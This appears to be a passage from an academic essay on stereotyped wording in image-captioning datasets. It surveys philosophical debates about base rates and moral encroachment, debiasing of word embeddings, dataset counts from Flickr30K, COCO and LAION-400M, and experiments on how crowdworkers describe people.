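Puddifoot argues that once people have other evidence, stereotypes tend to interfere with how they use it. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Claudia Cohen, people watched a tape of a woman, who had glasses and a beer, talking with a man. Those who thought she was a librarian were more likely to remember the glasses, and those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember the beer. In a 1976 experiment, people watched one man shove another. When the man who shoved was Black and the victim white, 75% called the shove violent, compared with 17% when the races were reversed. People also see members of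 a minority within a group, such as male nurses, as more alike than they are, and they attribute behaviour to character when it fits a stereotype and to circumstances when it doesn't.

The psychologist Lee Jussim reads Cohen's experiment more favourably. Participants who learned the woman's job before watching the tape remembered 7% more of her traits than those who learned it afterwards. Puddifoot answers that a smaller but balanced set of memories is often better than a larger, slanted one. For example, a hiring panel might remember a scientist's maternity leave and forget her prestigious research visit.

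A careful reasoner could use a base rate without this problem. Suppose the woman in the photograph wears a badge that says "manager", and that half of bosses wear such badges but only one in a hundred other people do. Of the 12 photographs in which she is the boss, 6 would show her with a badge, compared with about 0.9 of the other 88. The badge therefore outweighs the base rate, raising the chance that she is the boss from 12% to 87%. Puddifoot worries that people who stereotype will overlook the badge, forget it or explain it away.

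Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, asked participants about pairs such as Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. Before participants learned any facts, their stated beliefs treated the two people alike, while their implicit beliefs, which the researchers measured indirectly, followed the base rate. After they learned who had which job, their stated beliefs followed the facts, but their implicit beliefs barely responded to facts that contradicted the stereotype. When both people were men, the implicit beliefs followed the facts too, so gender seems to have been the obstacle.

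Puddifoot's case is strongest against quick, automatic judgments. Many of the experiments she describes did not test whether the stereotype was accurate, and she extends their results to accurate stereotypes mainly through invented examples about women in science. She claims only that avoiding stereotypes is often better for accuracy. Her evidence is also about people, and only tests on models can show whether captioning models have the same fault. A model could have it if training made "boss" so probable for a man in an office that a visible badge made little difference.

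### Moral stakes and the wrong of believing

Other philosophers object to some stereotyped beliefs even when the statistics support them. According to a view called moral encroachment, the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. A simple way to put this into numbers is to let *p* be the probability that the belief is true, *b* the benefit of holding it if it is true, and *c* the cost of holding it if it is false. The expected benefit exceeds the expected cost when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

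*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

A belief must be more than 50% likely to be true to justify acting on it if the harm of acting on it when it is false equals the benefit when it is true, and more than 90% likely if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Suppose a describer learns that one of the people in image 8063007 manages the other. On the earlier figures, the man has a 70% chance of being the manager. That is enough for a belief when the stakes are low, but far from enough if mistaking a manager for a subordinate because she is a woman is nine times as bad as a correct guess is good. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, which promises "good news" for readers of Gendler's sad conclusion, also addresses the problem through the risks of error.

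Raising the threshold does not work if the base rate is high enough. If men were 95% of bosses, the statistics alone would meet a 90% threshold. Sarah Moss's *Moral Encroachment* (2018) offers a different version, in which people may have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual could be an exception, a possibility that no statistic about the group can rule out.

Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), she considers someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. Basu thinks this can wrong the diner even if the belief is true and the evidence supports it, because people care about what others think of them as well as how others treat them.

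Georgi Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the view that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. In her central example, which is close to the photograph, someone sees a woman at a firm and thinks, "that woman is probably an administrative assistant", because most women at the firm are. Gardiner argues that such a belief can be morally bad without any change in the standards of evidence, and that it can't be judged apart from the believer's wider understanding. One person may think the firm discriminates when it hires, while another thinks women are naturally suited to assisting. They could form the same belief from the same figures, but only the second has a prejudiced view of women.

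I find Gardiner's "probably" hard for moral encroachment to deal with.

If most women at a firm are assistants, and an observer knows nothing else about a particular woman there, she is probably an assistant. Demanding more evidence does not make that false.

These philosophers were arguing about what people believe. It is unclear whether a captioning model believes anything, but the people who read its captions do. A blind reader who trusts a caption about a worker and her boss forms a belief about the woman in good faith, without being told that the only evidence was a base rate or describers' habits. The fault then seems to lie with whoever wrote the caption or built the system. Changing "her boss" to "perhaps her boss" would address much of Gardiner's concern about evidence, but it would probably not satisfy Basu, since the guess would still depend on the woman's sex.

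### Generic sentences

Phrasing can also make a base rate seem higher than it is. Generic sentences, such as "Tigers have stripes," describe a group without giving a number. Sarah-Jane Leslie (2017), in *The Original Sin of Cognition*, points out that people accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although only about one mosquito in a hundred does. She argues that when a trait is dangerous or otherwise striking, people need only a few cases to attribute it to a whole group, and that prejudice against social groups can grow in the same way.

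The tendency to generalize starts early. Leslie, in a passage that Gendler quotes, describes how nine-month-old babies who find that one object rattles expect similar-looking objects to rattle too. By their first birthday, children expect objects with the same name to share hidden properties, even when the objects look different.

Leslie was writing about generics rather than captions, and most captions are not generic. "Her boss," for example, is a claim about one man. But a developer who wanted a system to store people's expectations separately from what a picture shows might well write them as generics, such as "Bosses are men," which fits a country where 55% of bosses are men about as well as one where 95% are. A percentage with a date and a source would be safer. Leslie's concern is more serious for traits such as violence, where a few frightening cases can shape a belief about millions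 of people, than for the sex of managers.

### Awareness or blindness

Researchers who study language software have also argued about whether to remove stereotypes or keep them and control how a system acts. The argument began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. A researcher can measure how strongly an occupation is associated with women by taking its average similarity to words such as "woman" and subtracting its average similarity to words such as "man".

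*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) measured word associations in embeddings from web text. It found the same associations that psychologists had found in people, such as a link between female names and family. The later version of the paper gives a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the embeddings associated each of 50 occupations with women and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States.

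Another group, which Tolga Bolukbasi led, had proposed removing gender from the embeddings of words that should be neutral. If *w* is a word's list of numbers and *g* is a direction of length one that separates words like "he" from words like "she", the central step replaces *w* with

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*.

This takes out whatever part of the word lies along the gender direction.

In a passage headed "Awareness is better than blindness", Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of this method. They described artificial intelligence as perception followed by action, and objected that the method changes the perception when the problem is the action. Prejudice can return through other words associated with gender, and ideas about what counts as prejudice change over time. They also wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information", since an association that is harmful in one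 task can be useful in another. Software that screens job applicants should not use gender stereotypes about occupations, but software that infers from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs that information.

They wanted systems to have something like the explicit rules that people learn. Bryson (2016) compared such systems to children. Children may pick up bias just by learning a language, but adults can also tell them to treat every human being as equally important.

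Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took a milder line in the version that *Science* published in April 2017, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the main text, they call their work complementary to Bolukbasi's and leave out the passage on blindness. They recommend "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", for example through mathematical rules against discrimination or a separate part of the system that contains rules of conduct. Even in the 2016 draft, they did not wholly oppose removal, since they also advised developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible. That advice is hard to reconcile with a preference for awareness.

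Removing bias does remove information, but some of that information is easy to replace. A developer who needs the share of managers who are women can get it from labour statistics, which are more reliable than an embedding. An embedding also gives a single number for an association, which does not separate the influence of the workforce from that of prejudice. People's assumptions about a man and a woman in a photograph are harder to find elsewhere, so the argument for keeping the original data is stronger when stereotypes are treated as a record of people's expectations than as a source of facts.

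Caliskan and colleagues studied word meanings, not captions, but a captioning system that followed their advice could learn that people describing an image assume the man is the boss and still produce the caption "A man and a woman look at each other."

### Repeating a stereotype as a harm

A captioning system acts by writing sentences, so repeating a stereotype in a caption raises an ethical question even if knowing about the stereotype is harmless. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language. It distinguishes allocational harms, in which a system distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, such as stereotyping, in which a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than other groups or fails to recognize that it exists.

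Thirty of the papers justified their concern with stereotypes by pointing to possible allocational harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants, but only four proposed ways to measure or reduce such harms. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", because language passes on beliefs about social groups and helps to keep some groups above others.

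If that is right, a critic can object to the caption about the worker and her boss without showing that it kept any woman from being promoted. The fact that the man really was her boss would not fully answer the objection, because a system could write only true captions and still mention rank mainly when the man has the higher one. Van Miltenburg shared the concern about repetition, warning in 2016 that models might spread the idea that women are less suited to leadership.

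Blodgett and colleagues support their moral argument with research on language and society. They do not measure how much a single sentence strengthens a reader's stereotype, so their review cannot settle how to weigh a caption's harm against its usefulness. They also ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and the answers may not support removing stereotypes. For example, "female manager" marks the woman as an exception, but deleting "female" could leave a reader who cannot see the photograph picturing a man, with no way to correct the mistake.

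The case is harder when a blind reader asks who is in charge in image 8063007. The system could answer that the picture doesn't show this, and mention the man's crossed arms. It could add that two of the five original describers called the man the woman's boss. That is accurate about the describers, and it might help a reader who wants to understand other people's reactions to the picture. But it would also pass the stereotype on to a reader who may not have thought of it.

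## Counts of stereotyped wording in existing datasets

To measure linguistic bias, a researcher has to know how many photographs show people from each group. Nobody asked the people in Flickr30K's photographs about their ethnicity, so any count by ethnicity depends on someone's judgment of how they look.

### Babies in Flickr30K

While browsing the captions, van Miltenburg noticed that writers seemed to mention a baby's ethnicity only if the baby was Black or Asian. To check, he searched for "Asian", "white", "black", "African-American" or "skinned" directly before the word "baby". The search turned up 14 photographs. Two were false positives, because their captions mentioned a "white baby stroller".

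For each of the other 12, he counted how many of the five captions mentioned ethnicity. The average was three in five for Asian babies, two in five for Black babies and one in five for white babies. These averages are upper bounds, since the search skips every photograph in which nobody mentioned ethnicity. For the same reason, no average can fall below one in five, so the average for white babies is the lowest possible.

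He then looked at all 697 photographs with the word "baby" in their captions and sorted them by eye. He saw a white baby in 504, an Asian baby in 66 and a Black baby in 36. Another 73 showed no baby at all, and 18 fitted none of his categories. Putting the two counts together gives these rates:

| Baby's apparent ethnicity | Photographs | Photographs with ethnicity mentioned | Captions with ethnicity mentioned |
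|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (1.0%) | 5 of 2,520 (0.2%) |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (4.5%) | 9 of 330 (2.7%) |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11.1%) | 8 of 180 (4.4%) |

The upper bounds had put Asian babies first, but Black babies have the highest rate once the unmentioned cases are in the total.

Van Miltenburg's count for the Asian group includes some captions that give the mother's ethnicity and not the baby's, such as "An Asian woman holds a baby girl". All three photographs also have a caption that calls the child Asian, so including these captions affects the 2.7% but not the 4.5%. The search may also have missed cases, such as an "Asian infant".

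Twelve photographs are weak evidence. One more would raise the figure for Black babies from 11% to 14%, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 3% to 26%. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Black and white babies about once in 600 tries. For Asian and white babies it would do so about once in 18, just missing the usual threshold of one in 20. Even these odds overstate the evidence, because van Miltenburg tested the pattern on the same captions in which he had noticed it, and one worker may have written several of them.

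*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reports a similar pattern from a much larger count. The researchers searched the COCO training captions for racial terms and checked ambiguous words such as "white" by hand. Caption writers used such terms for people who appeared Black 0.54% of the time and for people who appeared white 0.03% of the time, an eighteenfold difference. These two rates are estimates because the researchers took the proportions of each group from a different part of the dataset. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

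### What recurs in Dutch and German

A 2017 comparison by van Miltenburg and colleagues found the same habit in Dutch and German captions as in American ones. English and German writers mentioned ethnicity slightly more often than Dutch writers, but the researchers declined to treat this as a sign of who is more racist. Some of the photographs showed Scotsmen in kilts or South-East Asian dancers in traditional costume, and people wear such clothes partly to show which group they belong to. A count of ethnicity words does not distinguish captions for these photographs from the ones about babies. It also misses indirect mentions of whiteness, such as "blonde".

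The English captions contained more negations than the German ones because they were longer, averaging 12.5 words against 8.8. Both languages had a little over four negations per 10,000 words. The Dutch captions had about two, which caption length does not explain. Only four photographs had captions with negations in more than one language. Three showed shirtless people, and the fourth showed a man with two prosthetic legs, whom writers in all three languages described as having no legs.

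Some guesses were peculiar to one writer. A German worker, for example, described two airline stewards in trouser suits as well-dressed lesbians. Other differences, like the one over the street organ, came from what the writers knew. Two American workers recognized a Denver Broncos jersey, and no Dutch or German worker did. Three Dutch workers recognized the Tuileries Garden in Paris in a photograph, while one American took it for the Washington Monument. At least one Dutch worker mistook American football for rugby in each of the seven photographs of it, and at least one American called the game soccer or football in each of the three photographs of rugby. These errors go beyond the picture, as "her boss" does, so a count of wrong guesses would include both kinds, but the sports errors come from unfamiliarity with a sport and are not about a social group.

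A later study tried to measure mention across many more languages. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* used captions of 3,600 photographs in 31 languages, machine-translated into English. The researchers first went through the photographs and noted which of 25 kinds of thing each one showed, such as people, clothing or sky. For each language they could then calculate

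mention rate = captions that mention the thing ÷ all captions of pictures that show it,

averaged over the pictures. The rate was about 66% for people and 7% for jewellery. It varied most between languages for the sky. Languages from nearby places tended to have similar rates, though the correlation was weak (0.34).

Only two people per language wrote these captions, so the researchers compared English and Japanese again on COCO, where about 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English ones. These comparisons show that writers in different languages leave out different things even when they see the same picture, but they don't measure stereotypes. The instructions, unlike Flickr30K's, also allowed reasonable assumptions, such as calling a mix of adults and children "families", so a high rate of inference in these captions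 would partly reflect the instructions.

### Twenty ways to label a person

Ethnicity is one of many things a writer can mention. In 2018, van Miltenburg and colleagues listed the phrases that Flickr30K's writers had used for people and found 19,634 different ones. That was too many to sort by hand, so they kept the 5,526 that ended in "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "male", "female" or a plural. Correcting typing errors and dropping irrelevant words left 3,401. They sorted the describing words in these labels by meaning, so that "African-American young man" went under both ethnicity and age. They ended up with 20 categories and 341 labels that did not fully fit. Six of the categories give an idea of the range:

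| Category | Examples from Flickr30K |
|---|---|
| Hair | bald, curly-haired, dirty-blonde |
| Clothing | shirtless, kilted, casually dressed |
| Attractiveness | hot, ugly, adorable |
| Mood | pensive, curious, angry-looking |
| Religion | Amish, Mormon, Buddhist |
| Social group | unemployed, middle class, trash |

Some of these labels, such as "unemployed", are guesses. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a similar finding from a collection of face descriptions, of which 85% mentioned physical features and 46% mentioned something the writer had inferred.

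If people choose among 20 kinds of attribute, and among many words within each, then five captions are a very small sample of how people would describe a given person. A dataset may therefore not be representative of human descriptions even before anyone removes words from it.

The taxonomy gives little information about bias, though. It records which labels exist but not how often writers used them, so "trash" and "young" are listed in the same way even if only one worker wrote "trash", and only once. It doesn't connect labels to the people in the pictures. Because it keeps only labels that end in words like "man" or "girl", it also leaves out "boss", "worker" and most other words for jobs.

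The labels were more useful for checking software. Van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, extended the list to 40 categories of modifier and searched for them in the output of nine captioning systems from 2016 and 2017. No system used more than 13 categories, so most of the variety in the human descriptions was missing. Some of the skew remained, since the systems gave hair colour only for women and ethnicity only for Asian people. He cautioned that a single annotator had developed the categories and that another might sort the words differently.

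### Skin tone in COCO

Van Miltenburg sorted his baby photographs alone, whereas Zhao and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs. Three workers rated each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The researchers took the majority rating and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. They classed 61% of the people as lighter and 8% as darker. The workers were unsure or disagreed about the rest. The researchers generally gave each photograph the label of the person who appeared largest in it.

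Two workers who judged the same person differed by nearly nine tenths of a step on average. It made almost no difference whether they were of the same race. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, measured agreement for another set of photographs with a statistic called kappa. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate that chance would produce, then

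κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.24 for the six skin types and 0.59 for lighter against darker. It was 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.89 for gender. Merging the six types into two therefore makes the labels much more reliable, at the price of treating everyone on each side of the line alike.

A cheaper method is to infer a person's group from the captions, as earlier researchers had done with gender in COCO. Zhao and colleagues compared the inferred labels with their own for 5,413 photographs. The two sets agreed for about 66% of the photographs and rarely contradicted each other. In almost a third, however, the person was too small to judge or the photograph showed people of more than one gender. The method would work very badly for ethnicity. In van Miltenburg's data, it would have found only five of the 504 white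 babies.

Captions of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people could also differ because the scenes differ. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes, for example, appeared disproportionately often with lighter-skinned people. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues covered every person with a patch of the picture's average colour and used an image-recognition network to compare the remaining scenes. They paired each photograph of a darker-skinned person with a similar one of a lighter-skinned person and kept the closest 40% of the pairs, a total of 876 photographs.

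They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, and scored them by AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so guessing gives 50%. A classifier that saw only the masked pictures scored 44.7%, with a margin of about nine points, so it did no better than guessing. Classifiers that read the human captions did better:

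- One that used a numerical summary of each caption's meaning scored 68.9%.
- One that used only the 100 commonest words, without racial terms, scored 61.8%.

The captions of lighter-skinned people were also more positive, by a tiny but statistically significant margin. VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of text from −1 to 1, gave them an average of 0.073, compared with 0.059 for the captions of darker-skinned people.

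Zhao and colleagues conclude that people choose different words for similar pictures depending on skin colour, but the words that best predicted skin colour make this less convincing. In the human captions, the best predictors of darker skin were "cat", "clock", "tennis", "umbrella" and "pizza", and "train" and "cake" were among the best predictors of lighter skin. People mostly write "cat" because the picture contains a cat. The paired pictures were similar by the network's measure, but they could still contain different objects, and a classifier trained on 700 masked pictures may have been too weak to detect this. The difference in racial terms is better evidence of biased wording than any difference that remained after the matching.

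### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Web collections are too large to label by hand. Girrbach and colleagues used three vision-language models to label the gender and ethnicity of people in samples of several million image regions. They then trained smaller classifiers, mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, and used them to label about 200 million people in LAION-400M. The classifiers labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, and labelled the ethnicity of more than half as unclear.

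The researchers next selected images whose alt-text contained any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out unclear and mixed cases. A group that made up 2% of the dataset and 3% of the crime-related images would have a change of +50%.

| Group, as labelled by software | Change in share among crime-related images |
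|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These figures count crime-related words, so they do not show that the texts call Middle Eastern people criminals three times as often as expected. The list includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "arrest", "prosecution", "acquittal" and "battery", which might refer to a phone battery. Alt-text goes with a whole image, so a prosecutor or a victim counts as much as the accused. An accurate caption on a news photograph adds to the total just as a slur does. The figures do show what a model encounters during training, which may matter more for its later behaviour than why each text was written.

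Negative wording followed a similar pattern. Excluding neutral texts, 33% of texts with images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest share was 40%, for people labelled Middle Eastern. However, a separate program for detecting hate speech gave higher scores to texts with images of women. Many of the highest scores went to sexual content, so measuring only general tone would have made the descriptions of women seem more favourable than they were.

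The ethnicity labels are much less reliable than the gender labels. Two people labelled 648 of the images as a check, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.654 and with the classifier with an average kappa of 0.638. The classifier therefore agreed with a person about as well as a second person did, but the two people's own agreement was only moderate. If eight labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they disagreed on about three images in ten. Disagreement was high among the white, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, which matters because the Middle Eastern group has the most striking figure in the table.

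The association between Middle Eastern people and crime words may also be partly circular. To find training examples for each ethnicity, Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-text for related countries and terms. If many of the images they found for the Middle East came from news about wars, the classifier could have learned to treat signs of conflict as signs of ethnicity. Part of the association would then come from how the classifier was trained.

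### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues also examined whether gender skew in data is associated with gender skew in models. They used lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose text contained it and which showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They measured how strongly CLIP associated the word with pictures of women rather than men. They also had the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures for each word, aiming for 100 usable ones per word, and calculated the share that showed women.

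A straight line relating skew in the data to skew in the model accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. These figures are the basis for the paper's statement that the data predict 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

The percentage measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not how much bias the data cause. Suppose that women appear in 30%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three jobs, and that a model draws women 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so the data predict 100% of the variation, even though the model's share of women is 20 percentage points too low in every job. Something similar seems to happen in practice, since many words that appear mainly with women in LAION-400M still produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion. Experiments on training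 data examine this kind of amplification directly.

The result is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data to test whether its bias would change. A word's direct link with women may be a proxy for other patterns, such as the clothes, settings and neighbouring words that go with it. The versions of Stable Diffusion they tested were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers assumed was similar to the one they studied. One of the models used to label the studied dataset also labelled the generated pictures, so shared mistakes could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

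The line fit the crime words poorly when they were taken on their own, even though nearly all of them skewed towards men in both the data and CLIP. There were too few examples of people who were not white to draw a conclusion about ethnicity. The strongest link between data and models is therefore for gender, although the audit's most alarming figures are about ethnicity.

### From counts to edits

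Counts show what writers mention but not why, and a count of "African-American" can't show whether the baby is American. The baby counts do allow an estimate of how much removal would change the data. Ethnicity appears in 22 of the 3,030 captions of white, Asian and Black babies. Deleting all 22 captions would shift the data by an average total variation distance of about 0.007 per photograph, compared with 0.8 for the photograph of the supposed boss. Deleting only the ethnicity words would change the wording even less. A researcher could also balance the groups by adding "white" to about 107 captions of white babies, to match the 4.4% rate for Black babies. That would change nearly five times as many captions and produce text that hardly anyone writes.

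Van Miltenburg's worry about representativeness therefore seems weak for this habit, at least in terms of how much the edit would change the dataset. The counts don't show whether the edit would help. A captioning model might learn nothing from 22 captions, or it might pick up the same habit from captions about adults. A researcher would have to train the model on both the original and edited datasets to find out.

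## Experiments with people who write descriptions

Van Miltenburg's worry that removing stereotypes would hide how people describe images assumes that people describe them in a fairly consistent way. Counts of finished captions are a poor test of this assumption, because the workers within each dataset followed the same instructions. In an experiment, a researcher can keep the picture or the behaviour the same and change the person in it, the writer or the task. If stereotyped wording varies with such changes, then captions from one task mainly reflect that task.

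### Negations and explanations

*The Negation Bias* (Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus, 2010) tested whether people use more negations when someone's behaviour breaks a stereotype. In one experiment, participants chose between paired Dutch sentences, such as "The rock musician did not leave a messy hotel room" and "The rock musician left a neat hotel room". They picked the negated version more often for a rock musician than for a cleaner who had left the room in the same state.

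In another of their experiments, which was closer to captioning, participants wrote down their impressions of a man or a woman who either played rugby or did jazz ballet. They used more negations for the male dancer and the female rugby player. In a final experiment, people who read negated descriptions tended to see the behaviour as an exception and attribute it to circumstances.

Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*, later repeated one of the 2010 experiments with new materials and 693 participants in five languages. Participants read, for example, that a student or a housewife washes the dishes immediately after dinner. They then rated how appropriate it was to call that person "tidy" or "not messy", on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers measured the size of the effect with partial eta squared,

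η²ₚ = *SS*(effect) / (*SS*(effect) + *SS*(error)),

where *SS*, the sum of squares, measures how much the ratings vary. The result is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. The effect here is the extent to which breaking a stereotype shifts people's ratings towards the negated wording.

| Language | Rating of negations, behaviour fits stereotype | Rating of negations, behaviour breaks stereotype | Effect size (η²ₚ) |
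|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 3.94 | 4.37 | 0.31 |
| Serbian | 4.15 | 4.53 | 0.19 |
| English | 4.86 | 4.98 | 0.05 |
| Finnish | 4.47 | 4.61 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | 4.58 | 4.71 | 0.02 |

Participants rated negations higher for stereotype-breaking behaviour in all five languages, but the effect was much smaller than the 0.46 of the original experiment. The effect was smallest in Dutch, the language of the original experiment. Participants in every language also preferred plain words such as "tidy" to negations, even when the behaviour was unexpected.

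Two earlier runs in English, one in the UK and one in the US, did not find the effect. Beukeboom and his co-authors attribute this to a translation error that led participants to rate how "applicable" the descriptions were instead of how "appropriate". If they are right, one word in the instructions was enough to hide the bias. The bias may also be so small in English that some samples miss it. The abstract of the 2010 paper also uses the word "applicability", although its participants read Dutch.

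The replication covered only ratings, so the evidence that people write more negations unprompted still comes from the rugby and ballet experiment. This fits the Flickr30K data, where negations were rare in all three languages.

People also tend to give reasons for behaviour that surprises them. Sekaquaptewa, Espinoza and colleagues (2003), in *Stereotypic Explanatory Bias*, used this tendency to measure stereotyping. They gave white psychology students 25 sentence beginnings to complete. Nine were neutral, and the other 16 described behaviour that either fitted or broke stereotypes of Black people. In an invented example, one student might complete "Darnell won the chess tournament" with "because his opponent was ill", and another with "and went home happy". A student who gives reasons mainly for the stereotype-breaking behaviour has a strong bias.

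In the first experiment, with 55 men, some of the students then talked with a Black partner who worked for the researchers. Those who had more often explained the surprising behaviour by outside circumstances got lower ratings for their behaviour in the conversation. In the second, with 79 men and women, the measure helped predict whether students chose to ask their partner a stereotypical question.

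A photograph seldom shows why somebody is doing something, so a reason in a caption is usually an unwarranted inference. But the measure is useful only because students differ in how much they explain. With five captions per photograph, the result may therefore depend a good deal on which five people wrote them.

### Describing people at work

People also tend to describe expected people and behaviour in more abstract terms, a habit called the linguistic expectancy bias. In *Does the Linguistic Expectancy Bias Extend to a Second Language?*, Garrido, Saraiva and Semin replicated it in Portuguese by having participants write about men and women who behaved in stereotypically male or female ways.

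In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) looked for the same bias among crowdworkers who described photographs. The 12 photographs showed bartenders, firefighters and police officers, with one Black woman, one Black man, one white woman and one white man for each job. Each person was smiling, in uniform and alone. Workers in the US earned a dollar per photograph, many times what Flickr30K's writers got. Otterbacher analysed 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers.

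Some workers saw only the photograph, while others also saw three "popular tags" ("smile", "strong" and "clever") that Otterbacher had in fact chosen. Otterbacher used the tags to hint at the purpose and audience of the descriptions, because earlier research suggested that some linguistic biases appear only when people have a purpose in mind.

An abstract description interprets the person, as in "Arrogant, takes job seriously, very family oriented". A concrete one gives only visible details, as in "Black female firefighter in her gear holding a hose". Otterbacher used software to count subjective words and had three people judge whether each description mentioned character or mood.

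| | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Race of the person shown | White bartenders got more subjective words than Black ones | The same for bartenders; workers also mentioned character or mood less often for Black bartenders and firefighters |
| Gender of the person shown | No reliable difference | Men got more subjective words than women among bartenders and firefighters |
| The worker's own group | No reliable difference | White men described white men more abstractly than other people; white women showed no such preference |

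With the tags, the odds that a description mentioned character or mood were roughly 30% lower for female bartenders and firefighters than for male ones. Without the tags, workers had shown no such difference between men and women.

The results fit the theory only loosely, though Otterbacher was struck by how well it had predicted them. Women held 56% of bartending jobs in the US, so the theory predicted no gap between male and female bartenders. Yet with the tags, the gap in subjective words was clearer for bartenders than for firefighters, only 3.5% of whom were women. It did not appear for police officers, 14% of whom were women.

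Another problem is that the study used only two photographs of Black bartenders and two of white bartenders, so any difference between the groups may come from something incidental, such as one person's friendlier smile. This matters less for the comparison between workers who saw tags and workers who did not, since both described the same photographs. However, Otterbacher analysed the two conditions separately and did not test directly whether the gaps had grown.

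Van Miltenburg suspected that workers guess because nobody tells them what the captions are for. Here a hint about the purpose was followed by more bias, which seems to count against that explanation. But the hint was three flattering words, presented as samples of what other people wrote, and it did not tell workers who would read the description. The words themselves may also have added bias, since "strong" may come to mind more readily for a male firefighter than for a female one. A test of van Miltenburg's explanation would have to name a reader and leave out the sample words.

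The experiment is better evidence about the effect of showing workers each other's answers. A twelve-point checklist for people who design crowdsourcing tasks, in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, includes a question about this. Copying can even produce a skew that was absent at the start. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* reports an experiment in which information passed along chains of people, each learning what the previous person had remembered. In the first generation, errors that fitted gender stereotypes were about as common as errors that broke them, at 26% and 27%. By the fourth, the rate of errors that fitted stereotypes was still 26%, but the rate of errors that broke them had fallen to 18%. The five writers who described each Flickr30K image worked independently, which protected the captions from this kind of drift.

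### Portraits with nothing else to describe

Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, avoided the problem of too few photographs by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in them wear the same grey T-shirt and look straight at the camera with a neutral expression, against a white background. They had stated their own gender and race, so nobody had to judge these from the pictures. Three workers in India and three in the US described each portrait with ten labels of one or two words. The workers were instructed to choose labels that "best describe the image content".

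Workers went well beyond the content. About half of the descriptions contained at least one abstract label, which could be a judgement ("beautiful"), a personality trait ("stubborn") or an emotion ("happy"). Of the American descriptions, 36% named an emotion or another passing state, even though the researchers had chosen portraits with neutral expressions. The researchers conclude that stressing "content" does not work, but they tried only one set of instructions, so a more specific rule might still work.

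What workers added depended partly on who was in the portrait:

- **Judgements:** Workers made these less often about Black men than about any group of women. In the US, the rates were 16% for Black men and 27% for white women.
- **Shape:** About 80% of descriptions of Asian women mentioned the shape or size of a feature, such as "round face". For white women, the figure was 60% in India and 70% in the US.
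- **Gender and age:** Workers mentioned these less often for Asian women than for several other groups.
- **Traits and emotions:** The researchers found no reliable differences between groups.

Race labels, which include nationality and religion, varied the most. The table combines the figures for men and women.

| Race of the person in the portrait | Indian descriptions that mention race | American descriptions that mention race |
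|---|---|---|
| Asian | 57% | 60% |
| Black | 39% | 41% |
| Latino | 30% | 35% |
| White | 29% | 34% |

These figures only partly support Otterbacher and colleagues' view that workers see white people as the default. In both countries, workers mentioned race more often for Asian people than for white people. But they mentioned it about as often for Latino people as for white people, and not reliably more often for Black women than for white people.

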